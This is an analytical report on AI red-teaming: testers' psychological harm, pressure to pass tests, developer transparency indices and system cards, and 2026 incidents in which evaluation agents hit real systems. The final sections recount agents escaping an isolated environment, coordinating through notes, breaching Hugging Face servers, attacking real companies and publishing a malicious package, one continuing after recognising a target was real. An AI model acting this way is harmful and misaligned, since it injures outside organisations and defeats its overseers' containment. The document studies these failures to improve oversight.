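Researchers have to ask testers about themselves and about what managers did with the test results, because refusal rates and harm ratings cover neither. So far this research consists of one small before-and-after study, several sets of interviews and some arguments based on similar jobs.

### Attacking a stereotype about oneself

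People from a stigmatised group may be the best judges of insults aimed at it, but testing an AI model for such insults means provoking it to produce them. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, studied how doing this affected 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Koreans call these universities *jibangdae*, a derogatory term, and many people assume their graduates are less able, a stereotype that affects hiring and even marriage.

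The recruitment notice warned of offensive content, and 117 people expressed interest. Kim and colleagues asked applicants about bad experiences with the stereotype and gave them a questionnaire on trauma symptoms. They excluded seven who showed signs such as disturbed sleep or hypervigilance, and gave them information about counselling. Participants received $38 for a session of 120 to 150 minutes and kept the full amount if they stopped early. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress and could end the session.

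After a 20-minute lesson on AI bias and red teaming, participants had 45 minutes to try to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, demean *jibangdae* graduates. One stopped ten minutes early. They made 82 attempts and rated 52 as successful, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as failures. Because they scored their own attempts, the 63 per cent success rate isn't comparable with rates scored by an independent judge.

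Participants completed the same questionnaires immediately before and after the task. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Change | Effect size | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | < 0.001 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | < 0.001 |
| Stigma consciousness (expecting others to judge one by the stereotype) | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
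| Collective self-esteem (regard for one's group, and belief that others respect it) | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | 0.27 | 0.241 |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | 0.08 | 0.708 |

The first three results would remain significant after correction for six comparisons, but the fall in collective self-esteem would not. Kim and colleagues suggest that participants protected their individual self-esteem, perhaps by seeing their pain as a contribution to others. But the published test statistic implies a small fall in individual self-esteem, with an effect size of 0.27, and a study of 20 people could easily have missed a real fall of this size. A study that small has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.66 or larger.

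Five participants had reactions, including a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that personal achievement was out of reach, that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One of the five had rated his discomfort with the stereotype at the lowest level, yet he felt ashamed of drawing on his own experiences to try to get the chatbot to call him inferior. All his attacks failed, so testing can hurt testers even when the system behaves as it should.

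Participants were more positive in interviews afterwards. Many took pride in their successes, and most said they would take part again. They described a new sense of agency, seeing themselves as people who could challenge AI systems and protect others from them. Kim and colleagues didn't measure agency on a scale before and after, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for distress. The introductory lesson had also presented red teaming as a way to make AI safer, which may have influenced how participants described their work.

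The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of attacking one's own group from the effect of reading any abuse, or of doing a tiring task under observation. The researchers also didn't measure participants again later. They offered participants a breathing exercise, a debriefing and contact details for free counselling, and no participants reported lasting distress. But participants completed the second set of questionnaires before the breathing exercise, so the results don't show whether this support helped. Because the screening removed the applicants at greatest risk, an unscreened group might react worse.

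### People who do it for a living

Professional testers may do this work every day. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that employers should treat the psychological risk as a workplace hazard. It cites interviews by Zhang and colleagues in which red teamers reported poor sleep, intrusive thoughts, hypervigilance and moral injury (guilt or shame about acts that violate one's own values). The testers felt worse about themselves as they got better at the work.

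The argument depends on a difference between red teaming and content moderation, which is that a red teamer may spend hours playing the abuser instead of looking at abuse that somebody else has written. Knowing that the victim is a machine may not be enough protection. In a virtual-reality version of Milgram's obedience experiment, participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner, although they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text. This supports the claim that simulated cruelty is stressful at the time, but it is little evidence either way about lasting harm.

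Pendse and colleagues also mention contrary evidence from Anthropic, which measured the well-being of its red teamers in an early exercise and found that they felt positive about the tasks. Those testers were mostly crowdworkers, so their experience may not match that of specialists who do the work for years.

Pendse and colleagues borrow remedies from other jobs. Actors use "de-roling" exercises to separate themselves from a character, which a red teamer might imitate by using a separate account and username for attacks. Managers can vary social workers' caseloads. Conflict photographers think of exposure to disturbing images as a dose of radiation and learn to notice when they have had too much. These proposals are sensible, but the paper doesn't test them on red teamers.

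Employment terms affect whether testers can use such protections. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, point out that salaried employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment and confidentiality agreements may prevent them from raising concerns publicly. Developers also use contractors and volunteers, some of whom receive publicity or free access to models instead of money. Labour protections become harder to enforce when a company passes the work to a chain of suppliers. The essay draws on research into content moderation and related work, and doesn't estimate how many red teamers face each problem.

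*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) provides more direct evidence from interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. The interviewees included testers at technology companies, outsourced testers, engineers who also tested, university researchers, a product manager and an outside expert on risk. More than half had under a year's experience, and only two were women.

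Most of their organisations offered no formal psychological support. One tester said that staff had "to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". A woman who worked at one company said that managers there gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women after men complained about how it affected them. Ren and colleagues report that managers considered women more "stable" and less likely to leave.

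Automation may not prevent testers' exposure to this material. An interviewee explained that people label harmful material partly to train the tools meant to replace them. Even if the tools work, somebody has to look at the material first.

### Where testers' skill comes from

The participants in Kim and colleagues' study were not AI specialists, but most improved quickly after their first success. They based scenes on their own lives. One, who had worked as a private tutor, asked the chatbot to play a parent who interviews a *jibangdae* tutor and then mocks the tutor to a friend. Others asked further questions when a reply made them uncomfortable by reminding them of past discrimination.

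Using this kind of skill may also cause psychological strain. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants who felt more frustrated had a larger rise in negative emotions (*r* = 0.54), and those who reported more effort tended to lose more self-esteem (*r* = −0.58). Kim and colleagues conclude that performance was associated with psychological strain, but these correlations don't establish this because frustration and effort are not measures of success. The paper does not report a correlation between successful attacks and distress, and with 20 participants even correlations as large as these are uncertain.

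Researchers who build attack sets tend to have a different kind of expertise. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* reports interviews with 22 people in eight countries, all with computer science backgrounds. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry. Twelve had created their own datasets, and ten had reused existing ones.

Twenty of the 22 saw red teaming as a search for prompts that make a model fail, so they valued coverage, variety and efficiency. The other two saw it as detecting unacceptable content. None of the 22 had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, though several thought such experts would help. One said that judging instructions for making poison gas requires a professional.

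Nineteen tested only single requests and replies, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants averaged nearly seven exchanges per attack. A dataset of single requests would miss such attacks, which depend on the tester noticing something in a reply and pursuing it.

The interviews also show how personal judgements enter a supposedly standard test. One researcher sampled mostly requests for illegal advice because he considered fake news about celebrities less severe. Another collected examples of stigma and kept those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. A third removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with their labels. All three decisions may have been correct, but a reader who sees only the final score can't assess them.

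Researchers who reused datasets also found that many prompts were near copies of each other. One said that prompts in BeaverTails often described the same harmful act in different words, and another found similar repetition in AdvBench. Their experience gives some support to Kaur's warning that related prompts don't count as independent trials.

Outside researchers can't always use the best method, either. One interviewee's laboratory lost access to OpenAI's models after the company's systems flagged the laboratory's red teaming as a breach of the terms of use. Another organiser had more than two million conversations to judge, too many for people to read. Such constraints help explain why researchers rely on automated judges even when they trust human judgement more.

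### Pressure to pass

Testers inside companies may find a serious problem and learn that nobody wants to hear about it. Ren and colleagues say some companies treat red teaming as "the last pass". Eleven of their interviewees described red teaming that began after the software was built, and four described testing just before public release. By then, a flaw in the basic design is expensive to fix.

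Some managers discouraged testers from finding flaws. One outsourced tester said that, on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that they should let the defenders (the blue team) win. Another said his team got into the backend of a weather prediction system and paused its sensors. The defenders couldn't fix the weakness, and managers ordered the attacks to stop. If the company then reported only the attacks it had allowed to finish, the system would look safer than it was.

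Elsewhere the threat model was a list of banned words. An expert who tested a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in its industry, because regulators would notice only the worst. Neither approach gives testers much reason to look for unfamiliar harms, such as a chatbot giving the wrong benefits deadline.

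Some organisations behaved differently. A team testing a psychological therapy system arranged for a counsellor to see users who showed signs of distress. University researchers said they reported findings directly to regulators, which companies largely avoided doing.

Closeness to developers has disadvantages too. One university researcher said that testers who know how colleagues trained a model tend to look for flaws that the training suggests, and become less inventive. Outsiders have more freedom, but less knowledge of the system and usually less influence over its release.

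Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, found the same timing problem in public exercises. The public could evaluate a finished product but had no say in what the developer built. The researchers conducted 26 interviews, including with red-teaming practitioners, and observed three public events. Organisers typically gathered a group, gave it access to a system, asked it to provoke bad behaviour, and analysed the results to reduce that behaviour and test later models.

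Singh and colleagues think testers should also examine the organisation behind the system, as military and security red teams often do. In the weather case, such a team would have asked how the attackers reached the sensors and also why the managers could stop the test. The events also taught participants how AI systems can fail, but educating the public this way does not necessarily make the product safer.

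### How common are these problems?

We can't tell from these interviews how common late testing is. Ren and colleagues recruited through social networks and then asked participants to suggest others, who may well have had similar experiences. Even if the 17 participants had been a random sample, finding that 11 of them described late testing would be consistent with a true share of 38 to 86 per cent.

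Refusals to take part make the findings less certain. For the study of attack sets, researchers invited 76 people and interviewed 22. Of the 16 industry practitioners they approached, 13 did not take part. Confidentiality agreements may keep the people with the most serious complaints from talking, and those who left because of distress may be hard to find. But people with grievances may be keener to volunteer, so the direction of the bias is unknown.

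Each interview also gives only one person's account. The managers in the weather case might have stopped the attacks for a reason the tester didn't know. To find out how often companies halt tests because the attacks are succeeding, researchers would need to survey all the testers at a range of developers, or compare dated test plans with release decisions.

### Requirements an auditor can check

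An organisation can guard against these problems without knowing how common they are. According to Pendse and colleagues, OpenAI's published approach to outside red teaming already recognises the importance of mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. An auditor needs to know which records would prove that testers received them. The table adds four requirements based on the failures that testers described.

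| Requirement | Record that would prove it | How to check the record |
|---|---|---|
| **Informed consent:** testers know the worst material they are likely to meet, and may decline it | Signed forms dated before the first session, with a description of the material | See whether anyone declined, and whether they kept their pay and received other work |
| **Exposure limits:** a maximum time per session and per week for each kind of material | Session logs with times, topics and a code for each tester | Compare the logs with the times in the run records |
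| **Right to stop:** testers can end a session without losing pay | A log of sessions that ended early, matched to the payroll | Ask testers anonymously whether they feel free to stop |
| **Access to counselling:** free and confidential, for contractors as well as staff, and available after the work ends | The contract with the provider, and its total number of appointments | Check waiting times and the languages offered, without asking for names |
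| **Fair pay:** a stated hourly rate that covers training, breaks and debriefing | Payroll records, including those of suppliers | Compare paid hours with logged hours |
| **Authority to delay a release:** a named person outside the product team can hold it back | A release rule signed before testing, and a dated decision on each serious finding | See whether testing began early enough to allow a fix, and who ordered any test to stop |
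| **Tracked response:** every finding has an owner, a decision, a deadline and a retest | A dated log of findings | Pick failures from the run records and look for them in the log |

The weather case shows why the organisation should also record every order to narrow or stop a test, including who gave it and why. Otherwise, the log could contain every documented finding but omit the most serious flaw because the testers were not allowed to finish documenting it.

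An empty log of stopped sessions could mean that the work was tolerable or that contractors feared losing the next assignment if they stopped. Confidentiality agreements can similarly deter testers from using counselling, so they should state that testers may discuss the effects of their work with a clinician and with other testers. Pendse and colleagues suggest that existing agreements may already allow this.

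The safe limit on exposure is unknown. Kim and colleagues found a large rise in distress after no more than 45 minutes, yet 14 of their 20 participants wanted a longer session, so testers' preferences are a poor guide to that limit. The benefits agency could start with short sessions for abusive material and lengthen them only if its own measurements gave no cause for concern.

The agency could ask testers to rate their distress from 0 to 100 before a session, afterwards and a week later, and ask colleagues who test only harmless questions to do the same. This would supply the comparison group and the follow-up that Kim and colleagues lacked. The ratings should go to the counselling service rather than to the manager who assigns the work, since testers who fear for their jobs have a reason to say they are fine. If the agency has only two or three Somali-speaking testers, even a group average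 could identify someone, so it should combine their figures with those of other teams before showing them to an auditor.

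## Reviews of published reports: what developers disclose about their testing

Developers usually keep session logs and lists of findings internal, so outsiders have to judge a test by what the developer publishes. Most often this is in a system card, a document released with a model to describe the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Some developers call it a model card or model report.

Researchers measure transparency by applying a checklist to developers' published reports. For each item, such as whether the developer names its outside testers, coders give full, partial or no credit. Two coders normally score each report separately, so their rate of agreement shows how much the score depends on the coder.

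The items serve different purposes. To understand a result, readers need to know what the testers tried and what they counted as a success. To repeat the test, another team also needs the prompts and the code. Even a clear report may omit what critics need to contest the developer's conclusion: what result would have changed it, and enough of the responses to argue that the judge got some wrong.

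### An early review of red-teaming reports

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises: tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Claude, plus the DEF CON contest. It found no agreed meaning of "red teaming". Some teams had a specific target, such as risks to national security, and others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Some early work called red teaming was closer to open-ended exploration of what a model could do.

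Reporting was just as uneven. Developers published examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, and the full set of attacks (38,961) in only one. Reports often gave crowdworkers' pay but not the cost of experts, and none gave the total cost of an exercise. All six exercises revealed problems, but none led developers to withhold the model. Developers often left out the details of their fixes, so the reviewers had trouble telling whether the fixes were good enough.

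The review also covered 104 research papers. In 69 of them, researchers tested only for harms that people define differently, such as hate speech. In 19, they tested only for harms that almost everyone would recognise, such as leaked personal data. Many papers omit the criterion used to judge whether an output was harmful, and without it a success rate for the first kind of harm means little.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues proposed questions for teams to answer before, during and after an exercise, including how much risk is acceptable, who will see the report and who must make the fixes. They also wanted reports to name the significant risks that a team knew it had not tested. In *Red Teaming AI*, Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024) wanted developers to explain how they had chosen a red team's targets, members and standards of success.

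Six cases found through public reports and news stories can't show how common these gaps were. Later reviewers covered more companies and scored them all on the same items.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering topics from training data sources to whistleblower protection. Companies averaged about 41 points. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The table shows how many companies received credit for the indicators closest to safety testing.

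| What the company disclosed about its main model | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| The thresholds at which it treats a risk as unacceptable | 7 |
| The outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
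| Code and prompts for repeating its tests of safeguards | 0 |

Companies publish capability results partly because they help sell the product, whereas risk results may help someone bring a lawsuit. Only IBM disclosed enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. The models scored, including Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, were current in May 2025, so the counts may not describe the same companies' latest releases.

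The average had been 58 in 2024, and Wan, Klyman and colleagues describe the fall as a deterioration. The averages can't establish that, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. The set of companies also changed, and 7 of them prepared their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. Specific facts that a company used to publish but no longer does are better evidence of deterioration. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

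Two people scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on 89.4 per cent. The average score before the companies replied was about 31, so two coders awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about 57 per cent of the time. That puts kappa at roughly 0.75, which is good agreement. This shows that the coders read the documents in the same way, but it does not show whether the documents are accurate.

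The companies' replies raised the average score by almost 10 points. In the 2024 edition, each company published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators after the researchers asked for reports. A low score can therefore mean that a company had not got round to publishing harmless information. The process also gives an advantage to companies willing to spend weeks on correspondence.

### Grades from a panel

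The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) instead grades nine companies on their safety practices. Seven experts assigned the grades using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, including public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. The risk assessment grade covers a company's own tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, independent review and rewards for reporting flaws.

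| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Comparisons over time are safer here because 35 of the 37 indicators carried over from the previous edition. The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, could still account for part of a change in the overall grade. Each of the seven experts also chose how to weight the indicators, and the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check how closely the experts agreed.

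The same company can score differently on the two indices. In the 2025 transparency index, Google received credit for one of the five risk indicators, while Anthropic and OpenAI each received credit for three, but the panel gave all three companies a C+ for risk assessment. Google may have published more in the meantime. The panel was also grading the testing itself, and a company can test more than it publishes.

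Most of this evidence concerns models rather than the products people use. The AI Agent Index, a survey of systems that act on a user's behalf, found only four agents with their own system cards, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A benefits agency couldn't learn from the underlying model's card how an assistant behaves once it can open a claimant's documents.

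### Standards for reporting a single test

An index can show that a company published a risk test without showing whether the report makes sense. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues wrote a more detailed standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). Each of its 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives, has a minimum requirement and a requirement for full credit. If a language model graded the answers, for example, the developer must at least name that model, and for full credit must also state whether anyone had modified it. These details matter because automated graders can recognise models from their own family and score them more generously.

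In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two of the researchers independently scored each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then settled the disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and invited the companies to object.

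Of the 23 criteria that could apply to a test, at least one report fully met 8, and at least one partly met another 8. No report met the other 7. Individual reports each met fewer criteria than this combined total. For its best-reported test, Anthropic met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and Google DeepMind met 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model turned out to have beaten them on three of the six tests and to be within the plausible margin of error on the other three. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version.)

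OpenAI reported the same score, 59 per cent, for o3 and its predecessor o1 on a test about problems in virology laboratories, in which each question had one correct option. SecureBio, which designed the test, later published a harder format in which the model must pick out every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, so a specialist could have suspected that the easier version no longer distinguished between strong models, but most readers would have needed a sentence explaining this.

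None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of how the testers got the best performance out of the model, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Without such a statement, a critic who finds a higher success rate can't show that the developer's own standard required a different decision. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but did not explain how it would combine the results into a verdict.

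The sample is small, with only three reports from spring 2025, chosen because they were among the most detailed available. The reports came out before STREAM, so their writers couldn't have followed it, and all three scorers had helped write STREAM. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

For adversarial simulation, the larger gap is that the first version of STREAM excludes red teaming. Other proposals are more general. In 2025, Staufer, Yang and colleagues proposed Audit Cards as a way to put test results in context (cited in *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). *Evaluation Cards* (2026) offers what its subtitle calls an interpretive layer for reporting. A checklist for red teaming could start with the minimum disclosures for an attack success rate and add who was on the team, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists among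 the factors that can change the outcome.

### Scoring a recent summary

The table applies a short checklist to the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September. Customers and journalists probably read the summary more often than the rest of the card. The table covers the summary's paragraphs on catastrophic risks, cyber attacks and safeguards, plus one detail about access from the paragraph on agents. An item gets two points if a reader could understand it without looking elsewhere, and one point if part of it is missing.

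| Item | What the summary contains | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested | An internal suite of cyber tests; outside testing of AI research ability, with no tester named | 1 |
| For how long | Nothing | 0 |
| With what access | Tests of agents ran without the extra safeguards used in production; nothing on what outside testers could use | 1 |
| On which version | The model's name, but no exact version or statement that it matches the released one | 1 |
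| With what harm criterion | References to the company's usage policy and a brief gloss on weapons thresholds; no definition of a "critical-severity jailbreak" | 1 |
| With what unresolved findings | Worse results on illegal substances, surveillance and influence operations; a filter that still raises too many false alarms | 2 |
| With what results by language or group | A general statement on bias and political even-handedness; no breakdown | 0 |

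The summary scores 6 out of 14 in total. The score does not cover the body of the card, which may well contain the missing items. Only one coder scored the summary, and a stricter coder might give the unresolved findings one point because the summary has no date for any fix.

Anthropic scores highest on the item that a company has most reason to leave out. But the summary describes results as "slightly lower" or "comparable" without giving rates, so readers learn the direction of a change but have no figure to dispute. The note about the filter also matters for fairness. Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works on the false alarms, and someone who writes in Somali can't tell from the summary whether those false alarms are more common in Somali than in other languages.

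### Full marks for a poor test

A developer could answer every question on the checklist and still describe a test that proves very little. For example, it might disclose that two named employees spent three days sending single requests about self-harm to a stated version, counted refusals as safe, and found a refusal rate of 100 per cent in every language. The disclosure would be excellent, but a model that refuses every message about suicide also refuses people who need help. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic made this criticism of refusal rates in a November 2026 paper.

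The same paper gives an example that tests of single requests would miss. A user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, but together they amount to preparation for a romance scam. Some developers test longer conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card from October, has a separate section on jailbreaks that take several turns. A checklist that records only whether a developer reported its jailbreak tests would give single-request and multi-turn tests the same credit. It would also give full credit for the kind of attack that Kaur describes, which is uninformative because it works equally well on safe and unsafe models.

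Another weakness of total index scores is that easy disclosures earn as much as difficult ones. All 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index received points for publishing terms of use and a change log. Only 5 of the 100 indicators cover risk assessment, so a company could in principle score 95 without publishing anything about its risk tests. Readers interested in red teaming should look at those 5 indicators and ignore the total.

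Length is no better as a guide. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on an OpenAI card from November, skips much of the document because many of its contents are there "in case something goes wrong" and look exactly as one would expect. Such material is still useful to an investigator after an accident, but it can make the few results that matter harder to find for someone deciding whether to use the model.

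### What different readers receive

Developers may withhold details because they could help attackers, give away commercial methods, let test questions leak into training data or invite lawsuits. Whatever the reason, withholding something from the public doesn't have to mean withholding it from everyone. Several developers already share details of their tests with government AI safety institutes. The benefits agency could divide its own disclosure like this:

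| Reader | What the agency provides | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants and the public | Harm criteria, number of tries, model version, rates in each language, known weaknesses | Understand the results and object to the criteria |
| An independent evaluator bound by confidentiality | The same, plus instructions, prompts, responses and the judge's settings | Repeat the test and contest individual verdicts |
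| A regulator | The same, plus the log of findings, decisions and fixes | Check whether anyone acted on the results |

A checklist applied to public documents covers only the first row, so it can't distinguish a developer that shows its full records to a regulator from one that shows them to nobody. STREAM partly addresses this by letting coders give credit for an omitted detail if the developer explains that it is sensitive and a third party attests to it.

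Credit for an outside review is worth only as much as the reviewer's attestation, and people disagree about how much reviewers should be able to publish. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an October 2026 Reuters article on a dispute over this question behind the AI industry's calls for independent review. "An independent expert reviewed our testing" could describe a month with the run records or an afternoon with a slide presentation. An evaluator of the benefits assistant could instead publish a statement that she had read all 2,000 questions about appeals, rescored 300 of the answers from the released version, and disagreed with the agency's judge on four. Nobody could use that statement to attack the assistant, and the agency's critics would know which four answers to ask about.

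## Incident reports: simulations that reached real systems

Developers' reports on their tests rarely mention harm to outsiders. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real organisations. Most of the evidence on these cases comes from the organisations responsible for the tests.

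In all these tests, the evaluators had switched off the filters that block cyber attacks in released products, because they wanted to measure what the models could do. That left containment and the models' own training to protect everybody else. Containment failed in three different ways:

- OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that OpenAI had built to keep them off the internet.
- Anthropic's agents worked in an environment that the testing company Irregular had left connected by mistake, so they had nothing to break out of.
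- AISI connected its agents on purpose but didn't restrict what they could do online.

ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* described agents as having "escaped" from Irregular's environment, but only OpenAI's agents escaped. The difference matters for prevention because trying to connect to the internet before each run would have revealed Irregular's mistake, but not the previously unknown software flaws that OpenAI's agents found.

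### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in isolated environments and got software packages from a shared internal service. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

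The agents exploited flaws in the shared service, reached the internet and guessed that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions to their tasks. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI gives this history in a technical report from August:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | During training, agents began leaving each other notes on the shared service. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed. |
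| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop. |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the service. It took the service offline, tightened access and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. |
| 8–13 July | Agents found another way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. |
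| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public about the intrusion. |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents. It stopped ExploitGym and informed Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public. |

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI linked the agents to the intrusion partly by luck. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. As Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with the attack.

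Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the missed warnings, which are probably the most useful part of the case for other evaluators. The monitoring tool worked on 27 June, and responders correctly identified the test that triggered it. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later because nobody treated the alert as a reason to stop for good. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' notes at the time. A written rule that any outside contact ends the test would have removed the need for them to do so.

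After the incident, OpenAI cut off outbound network access, removed the shared service from its research environment and shut down the research model. It also plans to run regular automated attacks on its own defences, monitor agents' reasoning more closely and set up a central process for handling incidents.

OpenAI also invited outside investigators, and two staff members from the evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack but not the warnings in May and June,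 so the public still depends mainly on OpenAI's account of why testing continued.

### The environment that was never isolated

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day, and had found three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it told Irregular and all but one of the affected organisations. It was still trying to reach the remaining organisation when it told the public on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the three incidents involved 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed.

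The tests measured how well a model could break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, which was false because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. They didn't say where the model was allowed to look. Three models went beyond the simulated network:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional company's name. In four runs it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the company was real but carried on.
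- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. Without a review, they might never have found out.

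Other developers had used the same environment. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had also attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target's (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 4 August, and Meta also disclosed a case. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from all three companies had compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. ITPro noted that Irregular's website also listed Google as a customer. The listing gave Google a reason to examine its own runs, but it is not evidence of an incident.

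Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the shared name to human error. Irregular's engineers check that fictional companies don't share a name with real ones, but this check missed an obscure web address. The company usually has two or three days to run thousands of simulations. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Agents in a cyber test are supposed to attack, so ordinary security software flags most of what they do and is little help in finding such incidents.

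Irregular plans to recheck each test before every run, because someone may register a fictional company's name after the test is built. It also plans to read more transcripts by hand and agree each test's set-up with customers in writing. A critic quoted by The Record accused the company of "using wordplay to obscure the deeper issue". The Record points out that Irregular examines only the shared name in its account, not the uploaded package or the scan of thousands of targets.

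### What Anthropic found later

Anthropic's first search used an AI agent to find transcripts of runs with possible internet access, but the agent missed some. Staff found the missed transcripts in August while gathering transcripts for METR. They included a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, September 2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure of a fourth case.

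Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude read those. This search found the same four cases and no others as severe. The result is reassuring, but the search would have missed any case that the initial scan didn't pick out.

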